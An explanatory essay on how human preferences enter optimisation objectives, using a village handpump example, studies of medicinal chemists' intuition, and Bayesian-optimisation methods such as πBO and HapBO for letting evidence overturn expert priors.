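# Building human preferences into a search objective, and the risk of entrenching existing views

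## How human preferences enter a search

Optimisation uses a systematic procedure, usually a computer program, to find the best option among many. Somebody has to define "best" in terms the program can apply. The engineers, chemists and AI developers who write these definitions often include their own preferences, partly because they know things about good pumps, good drugs or good answers that no instrument records. Some of these preferences reflect that knowledge and others reflect habit, but the program treats them alike. It may therefore keep returning what its makers already favoured and produce little evidence that they were wrong. Entrenchment occurs when a search makes existing views harder to correct in this way.

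### Search, objective, proxy and weight

A search is any procedure that generates candidates and keeps those that score best. The word covers a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the better old ones. It also covers the training of a language model, which nudges the model's internal numbers over and over in the direction that improves a score. The objective is the function that assigns the score. (Some fields minimise a loss instead of maximising a score, which changes only a minus sign.)

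For example, a search for a village water pump might find three designs, each scored between 0 and 1 on efficiency and on conventionality. Conventionality here means how closely a design resembles pumps already in use.

| Design | Efficiency | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the choice is real. In *Handpump standardisation in sub-Saharan Africa*, MacArthur (2015) put the number of people in the region who rely on handpumps for household water at 184 million, many of them using designs that are decades old, and wondered whether that was good or bad news.

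Engineers may favour conventional pumps because spare parts are easier to get, which is a sound reason. The *Handpump market study summary report*, for a study that UNICEF commissioned in 2008, estimated that about 35% of the region's handpumps were out of action at any time and listed a lack of spare parts as an important cause. A preference is a requirement if it serves an outcome the people concerned have reason to want, such as a pump that somebody can mend. But engineers may also like a pump because it is familiar. The website Engineering for Change called Zambia's leaning towards one model "possibly unexamined". A preference is a prejudice if it persists from habit, familiarity or group opinion and serves no such outcome. Design B scores 0.9 for conventionality whether the engineers' preference is a requirement or a prejudice.

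Experience does not favour one side either. The British Geological Survey's *Case Study Handpump Standardisation* describes how JICA, the Japanese aid agency, passed over the recommended pump in Zambia because acidic groundwater might corrode it, and installed another model with plastic parts. The PlayPump, a merry-go-round that pumps water as children play on it, is an example for the other side. According to Elrha's *PlayPump*, a case study in a guide to humanitarian innovation, it was very expensive and adults found it hard to operate.

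Efficiency also has a weakness, because it is only a measurable proxy for the village's real goal of having water every day for years. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice in drug research, where researchers commonly rank molecules by a few properties, such as toxicity, solubility and binding affinity (how tightly a molecule binds to its target protein), as a proxy for their promise as drugs. A search that pushes hard on a proxy can find options that score well on it without serving the goal it stands for, which is a different failure from entrenchment.

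No pump in the table is best on every criterion. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, gives the standard way to compare such candidates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front, and moving from one of them to another always lowers the score on at least one criterion. A, B and C are all on the front, but a pump scoring (0.6, 0.4) would not be, because C scores higher on both criteria.

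To get one answer out of the front, the engineers can set an objective weight, the number that fixes how much one criterion counts against the others. With a weight *w* on conventionality, the objective becomes

score = (1 − *w*) × efficiency + *w* × conventionality.

At *w* = 0, only efficiency counts, and A scores highest with 0.9. At *w* = 0.5, B scores highest with 0.75, followed by C with 0.60 and A with 0.55. The conventionality part of the formula is a preference term because it rewards what people prefer, and so helps to define success.

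The preference affects the result even before anyone picks a weight. Without the conventionality column, A dominates both B and C. B and C are on the front only because somebody decided that similarity to existing pumps is a merit.

### Why measurements do not settle the choice

Human preferences are unavoidable in most searches of any interest, most obviously because criteria conflict. Dang and colleagues point out that bulky chemical groups can strengthen a molecule's binding while making it less soluble or more toxic. A laboratory can measure all three properties, but not how much extra toxicity a given gain in binding is worth.

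People can state such trade-offs before the search, which then aims for one point on the front, or they can choose from a range of points after it. Champion calls a search "biased" if stated priorities steer it and "unbiased" if they do not ("biased" here does not imply prejudice), and argues that both kinds reliably reach the front. A Pareto-optimal result therefore does not show that the priorities were sensible. For example, engineers who weighted conventionality unwisely would still get a Pareto-optimal pump.

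Preferences are also needed when too many solutions satisfy the constraints. *Preference Discovery in Large Product Lines* (Lustosa and Menzies, 2021) uses a model of Scrum, a way of organising software projects, with 128 yes-or-no options. The model's constraints rule out more than 99% of the 2¹²⁸ combinations, but a solver (a program that finds combinations obeying a set of logical rules) can still produce tens of millions of valid project plans. A manager who needs one plan has to choose using criteria that the constraints don't include.

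The preferences a manager brings to a search often have no measure. Lustosa and Menzies borrow the architect Christopher Alexander's phrase "quality without a name" for the ill-defined criteria by which people recognise good work, and they offer two explanations for it. The first, from psychology, is that experts compress what they know into reactions that are quick but hard to explain. The second is that there are too many combinations to compare. There are 341,376 ways to pick three options out of 128, and stating in advance a preference between every two of those triples would take about 58 billion comparisons. Nobody has done that, so opinions about most combinations are bound to be vague. People are better at criticising specific examples than at stating general principles, so many systems show them examples and record their reactions.

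*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) makes a similar case for laboratory science. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for searches in which every test takes a lot of time or money. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to guide the choice of the next test. The tutorial warns that a search running by itself may propose designs that an expert finds implausible or does not trust, and it suggests letting the expert reject a proposal or pick from a batch.

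### Where to look and what to count

Suppose the pump engineers want the search to take account of their leaning towards conventional designs. They can include it as a belief about the facts or as part of the definition of success, and the risk of entrenching their views depends almost entirely on which they choose.

As a belief, it amounts to this: the most efficient pump is probably a conventional one. A stated belief about where the best candidates lie is a prior over the optimum. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, define it as a probability for each candidate *x*,

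π(*x*) = P( *f*(*x*) = min *f*(*x*′) over all candidates *x*′ ),

where *f* is the quantity under test and low values are good. Their method uses π in deciding what to test next, so that it leans towards candidates the user thought likely. When the tests are over, it returns the candidate with the best measured value, and π has no part in that step.

With such a prior, a search for an efficient pump would try B first and measure 0.6, then C at 0.7 and A at 0.9, and it would return A. The engineers would learn that their belief was wrong.

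If the same leaning enters the objective as a preference term with *w* = 0.5, the search runs the same three tests, gets the same three readings and returns B. No reading was faulty, so better instruments would not help. Even if A turned out to be perfectly efficient, its score would rise only to 0.60, below B's 0.75. With a smaller weight, a new reading might change the winner, but it would not show whether the weight was right. Tests can correct a pump's efficiency or conventionality score, but they cannot show that conventionality deserves no reward, because that reward is part of the standard the search uses to score results.

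Measurements can overturn a prior belief only if somebody makes them, and engineers with money for a single test would measure B and stop. Methods also differ in how well they recover from mistaken beliefs. *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reports that badly placed beliefs misled *πBO* more often than they misled a newer method. In *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum*, Souza, Nardi and colleagues (2020) warn against the cruder practice of excluding whole regions from the search, which can miss important ones. If the engineers had excluded every unusual pump at the start, they would never have tested A.

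The data that people supply can look the same in both cases. Two of the methods ask an expert which of two candidates is better, and both treat the answer as a matter of probability:

P(expert prefers *x* to *x*′) = *G*( *v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′) ),

where *v* is the value of a candidate and *G* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the method of Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, *v* depends on quantities that the experimenter can also measure directly, at a higher price. The expert's answers count as noisy evidence about those quantities, the measurements feed the same statistical model, and enough of them can outweigh a mistaken expert. For Dang and colleagues, *v* is the chemists' own utility, which the search can learn only from their answers. So an engineer who says that B is better than A has, on the reading of Haltia and colleagues,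 made an error about efficiency that a test bench will expose. On the other reading the engineer has reported what engineers want, and there is nothing for a test bench to contradict.

Both can occur in one system. When Haltia and colleagues optimise several quantities at once, they combine them with a formula, such as a weighted sum, which they assume someone has fixed beforehand. Measurements then correct the expert's beliefs about each quantity but don't change the formula. Their model also treats an expert's mistakes as random noise, so if the expert consistently favoured familiar options, the model would treat that bias as evidence until direct tests outweighed it.

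An experiment by Lustosa and Menzies shows how easily preferences can enter the measure used to judge a search, as well as the search itself. They ask whether respecting human preferences forces an optimiser into sub-optimal solutions, and answer that in their field it usually has not. On ten models, their program asked a few rounds of questions about which features to include, then found plans within 0.1% of the best in the sample. But the score that ranked the plans combined cost, past defects and past use with the share of preferred features included, so a plan could rank high partly because it matched the preferences. The preferences came from a routine that chose true or false at random, because no human would have sat through the 500 or more runs. The experiment is decent evidence that a program can find out what someone wants with few questions, but weak evidence that following those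 preferences doesn't make the plans worse, and it could not have exposed a mistaken preference.

To expose a mistaken preference, people need an outcome measure, a test of candidates that does not depend on the judgement of the people who supplied the preferences. For the pumps, it might be the share of each design still giving water after five years. Dang and colleagues had something close to an outcome measure in the number of known drugs their search recovered. They searched a library of 100,000 molecules that included known drugs for two target proteins. After screening 6% of the library, the search had recovered up to 16 of 37 drugs for one target and 37 of 58 for the other. The chemists who supplied the comparisons did not choose which molecules were on the list of known drugs. The test still favours existing views, because earlier chemists thought every drug on the list worth developing,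 and a good molecule of a new kind would not count as a success.

Choices much like the pump engineers' appear in other work. In engineering design, *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024) describes a method that lets an engineer mark features of a proposed program structure as wanted or unwanted, then adjusts the scores of candidates to match. The engineer may be marking what will be easy to maintain or only what such structures usually look like. In drug discovery, chemists choose between pairs of molecules, and the search learns from their choices how to balance binding, toxicity and solubility. Those choices may reflect knowledge of what fails in patients or the kind of molecule the chemists are used to making. When a language model is trained on human comparisons by the method in Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the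 answer people chose becomes more probable relative to the one they rejected, even if they chose it because it agreed with what they already thought.

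## Telling a real requirement from a prejudice

Before a design team encodes a preference, such as the engineers' liking for conventional pumps, it can ask four questions to find out whether the preference is a requirement or a prejudice.

### Four questions about a preference

One test is to ask the engineers which outcome the preference serves. They might answer that villagers can get parts for a conventional pump within a week, which villagers have good reason to want. Once the engineers have named an outcome, they can often score it directly. Suppose pump C looks unusual but takes the same seals and rods as the pumps already in use. It would lose points if scored on conventionality, but not if scored on the supply of parts. Engineers who can't name an outcome may be prejudiced, or they may know something they can't put into words.

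If there are records, the team can use them to check whether the preference predicts that outcome. Suppose it finds out what condition 200 pumps were in after five years (the numbers are invented).

| | Conventional pumps still working | Unconventional pumps still working |
|---|---|---|
| Parts dealer nearby | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| No dealer nearby | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
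| All pumps | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

In the rows above the bottom one, pumps near a dealer did better, and the design made no difference. The bottom row seems to support the engineers only because more of the conventional pumps stood near a dealer, so the team should reward a nearby supply of parts and drop conventionality. Dealers may stock parts only for common pumps, in which case buying conventional pumps does keep the water running. Even then, parts supply is the better thing to score, because an aid agency could pay a dealer to stock parts for a new design. The records also cover only installed pumps, so engineers who have always turned down designs like A will have no data on how A performs.

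A real requirement should survive new information and a change of wording. Suppose a dealer agrees to stock parts for pump A. If the engineers now prefer A, their earlier preference rested on a belief about parts, which should have entered the search as a prior. The team can also present the same facts differently. It might tell half the engineers that a pump works in 82% of villages and the other half that it is broken in 18%, or it might hide the maker's name. If the ranking changes, the engineers were responding to the presentation. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a stubborn prejudice can also survive new information.

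A preference is more likely to reflect a real requirement if the people affected share it. Engineers choose the pump, but villagers work the handle and local mechanics repair it. A short trial with some adult villagers would probably have shown that the PlayPump was hard for them to operate. Agreement isn't proof, though, since villagers who have only ever used one kind of pump may, like the engineers, prefer it because it is familiar.

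The engineers prefer conventional pump designs mostly because they are concerned about spare parts, and perhaps about whether local mechanics know how to repair the pumps. The team can score both directly. If the engineers still want to give conventional designs extra credit, they should give another reason before the team adds a weight for conventionality.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

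A team can take the demand for reasons too far. If it accepts only preferences with a stated reason, it will lose tacit knowledge, which experts in many fields can use but not explain. Lustosa and Menzies noted that people judge examples better than they state principles. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* describes tacit knowledge in medicinal chemistry, the branch of chemistry that designs drugs. Over their careers, medicinal chemists develop an intuition about which compounds will succeed, and rule-based systems and simple scores have not captured it well.

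Experts may also be right to look at only a few features. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) describes a comparison of prediction methods on 20 problems, from fish fertility to fuel consumption. Multiple regression, which weighs every feature, fitted the existing data best. But two rules of thumb predicted new cases better, because regression had also fitted chance patterns. One rule was to count the features in favour of each option, and the other was to choose by the most reliable feature that differed between the options.

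In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement and Klein for research on the skill of professionals such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular in this sense, unlike the future price of a single share. Poker qualifies despite the luck involved, because good play reliably improves a player's chances. Larrick and Feiler connect the two conditions in their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, noting that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

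These conditions apply to particular judgements more than to whole professions. A mechanic who repairs a pump finds out within weeks whether the repair held, so a mechanic's dislike of a certain valve deserves considerable weight. An engineer who chooses pumps for a province and then moves to another country may never hear how the pumps performed, and so could have twenty years' experience but little chance to learn which pumps last.

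Chemists seem to fit the same pattern. They learn fairly soon whether they can make a molecule, but it takes years to learn whether it will become a drug. In earlier studies that Kutchukian and colleagues review, chemists agreed more about how easy molecules were to make than about how drug-like they looked. The correlations (*r*²) for ease of making were 0.73 to 0.84 in one study and 0.50 to 0.63 in another, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 for drug-likeness. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the studies differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

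Researchers who collect preferences to train a model often ask for judgements that get the slowest feedback. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* describes a data set in which 35 medicinal chemists chose which of two molecules they would rather continue with, making more than 5,000 comparisons in all. The question encouraged quick, intuitive answers. The same paper notes that developing a molecule with the desired properties takes several years, so a chemist who picks the wrong one may find out very late or never.

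### What researchers found when they tested experts

Drug companies rely heavily on chemists' judgment about which molecules are promising. Lowe (2015), a medicinal chemist, wrote that medicinal chemists immediately start sorting any list of compounds, and he called the usual way of doing it "frankly, a bit mystical".

Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004), in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, tested this sorting at the drug company Pharmacia. Thirteen chemists reviewed about 22,000 compounds, split into 11 lists, and struck out any they considered undesirable. They did not know that every list also contained the same 250 compounds, which a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected.

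Lowe reports the results in a column that appears to describe this study. Any two chemists rejected the same compound only about 23% of the time. The figure was 28% for the 250 planted compounds, even though a senior colleague had considered all of them unfit. Some chemists saw the planted compounds again because they reviewed more than one list, and the second time they rejected them only about half the time. These inconsistencies can have lasting effects because, as Lajiness and colleagues point out, removing a compound effectively removes structurally similar compounds from consideration too.

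Going through 2,000 compounds is tedious, and Lowe concedes that fatigue may explain some of the inconsistency. Errors from fatigue are the least worrying kind, because a team can average out random slips by asking several people or asking the same person twice. Averaging works less well on stable personal tastes, and Kutchukian and colleagues found many such tastes. They asked 19 medicinal chemists to pick, from about 4,000 fragments (small molecules from which chemists build larger, drug-like ones), those they would be willing to develop. They then trained statistical models to predict each chemist's picks from the fragments' properties.

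The chemists were moderately consistent with themselves. When they saw the same fragments again, their picks had an average similarity of 0.52 to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity between different chemists' picks was 0.28. One chemist accepted 7% of the fragments and another accepted 97%. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, mostly on ones to reject. They tended to look at the same features but have different preferences about them. For example, several judged fragments mainly by their rings of atoms, but one of these chemists liked certain structures of three fused rings that another avoided.

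The chemists were also bad at reporting the reasons for their choices. On average they said they used about eight properties, but the models could predict their choices from only one or two. For one chemist the most important property was the size of the fragment, which that chemist had not mentioned. The models could have missed some weaker influences, although in tests on simulated choices the method correctly picked out at least four properties. A team that asks experts which outcome a preference serves may therefore get a sincere answer that had little to do with the choice.

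None of this shows that the chemists chose badly, because nobody developed the fragments and there was no outcome to compare with the choices. Kutchukian and colleagues also suggest good reasons for experts to disagree. Several different drugs can work on the same target, so chemists may sensibly pick starting points that suit their own skills. The science is still developing, and targets and safety standards keep changing.

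Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tested chemists' preferences against experimental outcomes in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. They studied a method of growing crystals in hot water, in which a metal oxide forms around an organic molecule called an amine. A crystallography database held 5,010 such structures, containing 415 different amines, and the most popular 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. To find out whether chemists had a good reason for favouring these amines, the researchers chose 27 popular amines and 28 unpopular or unused ones, all sold by major suppliers with no significant difference in cost. They ran about ten reactions with each, 548 in all, and set the acidity and the amount of amine at random.

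If the popular amines were better at forming crystals, they should have succeeded more often. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 unpopular ones (75%). That gap could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that the unpopular amines were better, but the researchers found no evidence that the popular ones were. By the definitions used here, the preference for popular amines looks like a prejudice, at least when it comes to forming crystals.

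The researchers then tested how such habits affect models that learn from them. They trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, and tested both sets on 110 new reactions. The best model trained on human-chosen reactions was right 69% of the time, and the best trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. The two disagreed on 23 reactions, all of which the model trained on human-chosen reactions predicted would fail, but 16 of them succeeded.

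The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the test reactions were also random. The human choices came from three students over three years and may not represent what the best chemists would do. The researchers then ran further reactions that only one of the models predicted would work, with mixed results. For two amines, each model had made such predictions, and the model trained on human-chosen data did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data had made such predictions, and at least one of those reactions worked for each amine.

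Connor Coley of MIT told Chemistry World that the researchers had arguably traded one form of bias for another, since somebody still had to decide how to draw the random experiments. He has a point, because the random values clustered around those in earlier papers. Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow doubted that the result would hold for new types of reaction. Neither objection explains why the popular amines did no better than the others in the same experiments.

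A popular choice isn't necessarily a prejudice, either. Jia and colleagues give the example of polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins to crystallise. It appears in 36% of the entries in a large protein database, but it works 59% of the time and some proteins will not crystallise with anything else, so chemists were, if anything, using it too little. Only its success rate distinguishes it from the popular amines.

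A shared habit does more harm than random mistakes because adding more people from the same field does not cancel it out. Another Chemistry World report describes this problem in programs that predict reaction yields. Experimental errors had little effect on their accuracy, but chemists' tendency to keep doing the same thing made them very inaccurate. This is a problem for methods, such as Haltia and colleagues', that treat an expert's mistakes as random noise. Shared habits also make the records a team might use to test a preference less reliable. In *Standardizing Substrate Selection*, Rana, Pflüger and colleagues (2024) argue that chemists choose such a biased set of molecules to test a new reaction that the results give too little information about where it works.

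These experts were all judging chemicals. *The Impact of Expertise In the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) studied people guiding an optimiser directly. Sixty people, 20 for each task, helped a program summarise a text, improve the colours of a photograph or simplify a 3D model. The program showed four versions, the person ranked them, and the program used the ranking to produce four more, repeating this until the person was satisfied. The researchers expected people with more expertise to get better results and be happier with them.

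Ou and colleagues found that novices could reach the same quality as experts. The novices also stopped sooner and were more satisfied, while the experts went through more rounds. This is modest evidence against the value of expertise. Each task had only 20 people across three levels of expertise, so the study could have missed a real difference between the groups. "Expert" meant only that a person had more experience than others in the study. The program had just four or five settings to adjust, which limits how much an expert could add. The quality measures, such as the similarity of a simplified model to the original, may also not have captured what the experts were looking for.

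Which group looks better can depend on the measure. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work (2026)*, a small study of people analyzing data with AI help, novices produced more complete work, but experts' work scored higher for validity (59% to 50%), and experts understood their work far better.

These studies justify less trust in experts than most teams probably give them, though none shows that expert intuition is worthless. The chemists' snap judgements lacked the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. A team can reasonably rely on a preference that nobody can explain if the expert gets prompt feedback. Otherwise, it should treat the preference as a guess to be checked, however senior the expert.

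### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose the team had a complete record of every choice the engineers had ever made. It still could not tell their preferences from their biases on that evidence alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by two things: a reward function *R*, which represents what a person wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how the person turns wants into choices, mistakes included. Very different pairs can lead to the same choice:

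- The engineer wants conventional pumps and always picks the one that best satisfies this want, so the engineer picks B.
- The engineer wants unconventional pumps and always picks the one that least satisfies this want, so the engineer picks B.

In symbols, let *p*(*R*) be the behaviour that the first pair, planner *p* and reward *R*, produces. If *p*′ is a planner that acts on the reverse of whatever reward it is given, then *p*′(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Watching more choices doesn't help tell the two pairs apart, because they predict the same behaviour for every choice the engineer could face.

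The second explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't rule it out. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, the absurd explanation is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols. The true explanation is probably not the simplest, because it has to describe both what people want and all the ways they go wrong. It is simpler to say that people make no mistakes and want whatever they end up doing.

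The team may well disagree about why the engineers chose B. One member might think the engineers want pumps that villagers can mend and are good at spotting them. Another might think they want efficient pumps but overrate familiar ones. Both explanations fit the choice. To decide between them, the team needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which the engineers' behaviour can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative.

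Methods that learn from comparisons already rely on such an assumption. The S-shaped curve in the previous section is based on the assumption that people usually choose the option they value more, which rules out the engineer who does everything backwards. But if an engineer consistently overrates familiar pumps, a method used to infer the engineer's utility directly from those choices will count familiarity as something the engineer values. Any method that fits objective weights to choices has this problem, however many choices it is given.

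Other assumptions can help separate the two. A team may assume that rewording should not alter a ranking, or that people who regret a choice after seeing its results made a mistake. It may also give more weight to what people say about their choices after careful thought. People make such assumptions about one another every day, which is probably why telling a friend's wants from their mistakes seldom feels impossible. The four questions rely on them too. For example, asking which outcome a preference serves assumes that liking a familiar pump for its own sake is not reason enough. Someone could reject that assumption, but the team has stated it openly.

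### Whether to keep, correct or replace a preference

Armstrong would keep people's quirks, and even many of their biases, when combining their preferences, because he is more afraid of losing a valid preference than of letting a bias in. He also expects quirks to do little harm, and offers an analogy that he admits is weak. If a government fixes the price of bread once and then leaves the market alone, bakers sell smaller loaves or more cake, and the economy loses a little efficiency. A powerful optimiser could likewise satisfy a quirk and still achieve most of what people want.

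The pump example shows where this fails. With thousands of designs to search, an optimiser might find an efficient new mechanism that fits inside a familiar-looking housing, and so scores well for both efficiency and conventionality. This is an excellent result if the engineers' preference for conventional pumps was a prejudice, but if they preferred them because of the spare parts, the village now has a pump that nobody can mend. The optimiser can work around a real requirement in the same way as a prejudice. When it has only the three original pumps to choose from, it can't work around either, so rewarding conventionality can leave the village without A's efficiency.

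Other theorists would correct preferences before counting them. The economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, distinguished the preferences people show from the "true" preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, proposed a more procedural test, in which a person confronts a desire with the relevant information, vividly and repeatedly, and the desire is rational if it survives. For the engineers, this might mean going through the failure records and spending a season with a village that uses pump A.

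This position supports the third of the four questions, and it suits cases where the missing information is easy to get. It has two weaknesses. First, nobody can observe what a fully informed person would want, so somebody has to guess, and the guess may reflect their own views. Second, some desires may persist however much information a person has, without serving any outcome that the people affected have reason to want. Brandt would call such a desire rational, but it could still be a prejudice by the definition used here.

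In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) described how people come to want less of what they can't have, usually without noticing, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. Villagers who have always walked an hour to a pump may tell a surveyor that they don't mind the walk. They already know how long it takes, so more facts may not change their answer, and a search based on their answers would give little weight to distance. A better test is to let people try an alternative, for example by putting a pump near some of the houses for a few months, and then ask again. Elster did not think all such adjustment was bad. People can also deliberately decide to make the best of their circumstances, and a team should not try to correct that.

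Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences fail to capture much of what people value. They think AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. The same idea works for a village pump. Villagers, mechanics and the water ministry might agree that the pump must give safe water every day and that a local mechanic must be able to repair it within a week. Any design that met these requirements would then be acceptable, even if the engineers preferred a more conventional one.

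People can read an agreed standard and object to it, which is hard to do with an expert's hunch. But a committee can write its habits into a standard as easily as an engineer can write them into an objective. Zambia had a recommended pump, but JICA still had reason to fear that acidic groundwater would corrode it.

For the pump search, the agreed standard is the best place to start because it covers what villagers can't do without. Where several pumps meet the standard, the team should go by what villagers and engineers prefer once they have seen the records and tried the alternatives. Armstrong's worry about losing valid preferences still applies to a hunch that an experienced engineer can't explain. If the hunch is that conventional pumps will last longer, the team can enter it as a prior and update it with the measurements, without either rewarding the hunch or discarding it.

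## Giving the search a belief that evidence can overturn

An engineer who suspects that conventional pumps are more efficient can enter the hunch as a prior over the optimum, which steers the choice of tests but adds nothing to any pump's score. A wrong hunch can still use up most of the tests a team can run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a belief while it helps and limit the harm if it is wrong. Most of this work concerns Bayesian optimisation.

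### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next test

Suppose the team wants the most efficient pump and can afford 20 prototypes. It builds and measures a few to start with, and then repeats four steps:

1. A computer fits a surrogate model to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the efficiency of every design that nobody has built yet and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs perform similarly, so its predictions are precise near tested designs and vague far from them.
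2. An acquisition function turns each prediction into a number for how worthwhile it would be to test that design next.
3. The team builds the design with the highest acquisition value and measures it.
4. The team adds the result to the data and goes back to the first step.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, counting zero whenever it falls short. If the surrogate predicts an efficiency of μ with uncertainty σ, and the best measured efficiency is *y*\*, then

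EI = (μ − *y*\*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *y*\*) / σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal curve.

Say the best prototype so far scored 0.70 and the team is considering two more designs, a conventional one, D, and an unconventional one, E. The surrogate predicts 0.68 for both. Its uncertainty is 0.05 for D, because the team has already tested similar pumps, and 0.20 for E. Expected improvement is about 0.012 for D and 0.070 for E, which is six times as high only because the team knows less about E.

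Ordinary Bayesian optimisation tends to try unfamiliar designs, which gives it some protection against habit. A prior in favour of conventional pumps weakens that protection.

Teams accept the risk because a good belief can save a lot of work. Hvarfner and colleagues tuned an image classifier with a prior centred on its published default settings. After 4 trials, their method, πBO, had exceeded the accuracy that ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached after 50. Those defaults came from earlier tuning by the software's authors, so the belief was based on evidence.

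Experts' knowledge also seems most useful early in a search. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik and colleagues (2023) had engineers and algorithms compete in a simulated chip-making task. The engineers did better early on, but the algorithms reached the tight final tolerances far more cheaply. Having skilled engineers start and an algorithm finish cost half as much as using engineers alone. This fits the idea of a belief that guides the first trials and then gives way to data, though a mistaken belief also has the most influence in those trials.

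### Four ways to limit a wrong belief

One safeguard is to fade the belief on a schedule. In πBO, the search picks the candidate with the highest value of

acquisition(*x*) × π(*x*)^(β/*n*),

where π(*x*) is the prior, *n* is the number of the trial and β is a number the user sets to express confidence in the prior. As *n* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the multiplier approaches 1 for every candidate, so the belief stops mattering.

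Suppose the engineers give D a prior of 1 and E a prior of 0.01 (only the ratio matters) and set β to 10. E's acquisition value is six times D's. At trial 10, E's weighted score is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 against 1 for D, so the search builds D. By trial 100, E's multiplier has risen to 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63, and its score is 3.8 against 1 for D. The search first favors E at trial 26, which is too late for a team with 20 prototypes.

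In practice, E's advantage of six would change as results came in. If conventional pumps kept giving poor results, their expected improvement would fall and E would win sooner. The team can also choose a smaller β. Hvarfner and colleagues set it to a tenth of the planned number of trials. For this team, that gives a β of 2, and E wins from trial 6. They warn that a β too high for the number of trials could reinforce users' beliefs, because the search would find improvements only in the region the users already favoured.

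Another approach lets the data outweigh the belief. BOPrO, an early example from Souza and colleagues, combines the user's prior with a model built from the results and uses the combination to choose trials. ColaBO, the method in *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization*, builds the belief into the surrogate. A Gaussian process amounts to a huge collection of curves that might describe how efficiency depends on design. ColaBO draws many of these curves at random and mostly keeps those that peak where the user expects the best design. It then adjusts each remaining curve to fit the measurements and uses the adjusted curves to calculate acquisition values. The belief has the most effect in regions with few measurements.

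This takes a lot of computing. *HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) reports that ColaBO took about 104 seconds per trial, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The delay would hardly matter to a team that needs a week to build a pump. But the computation needed to draw the curves grows exponentially with the number of variables the belief covers, so ColaBO suits beliefs about a handful of features.

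A team can also test a belief before using it. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe DynaBO, which lets users add new beliefs during the search. Each belief fades from the moment the user enters it, so entering the same one again renews some of its influence. Before accepting a belief, DynaBO samples candidates from the favoured region and others from around the best result so far. It accepts the belief if

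average promise of the favoured region − average promise near the best result ≥ τ,

where the surrogate supplies an optimistic estimate of each candidate's promise. Fehring and colleagues set the threshold τ to −0.15, so a region may look slightly worse than the current best and still pass. They suggest treating a rejection as a warning that users may overrule. That keeps people in control, but it also lets a stubborn user put the belief back.

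The last safeguard leaves the belief in place for the whole search and limits how much it can ever do. Guay-Hottin and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as α-πBO, and Giroux and colleagues built HapBO on it. HapBO picks the candidate with the highest value of

acquisition(*x*) × [(1 − *a*) + *a* · π(*x*)],

where π(*x*) is now a plausibility between 0 and 1 and *a* is the trust placed in the belief. However implausible a candidate looks, its multiplier never falls below 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.8 and a plausibility of 0 for E and 1 for D, E's multiplier is 0.2, and it wins at once by 1.2 to 1. A prior of exactly 0 would have shut E out of πBO for good, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. That is why πBO requires a positive prior everywhere.

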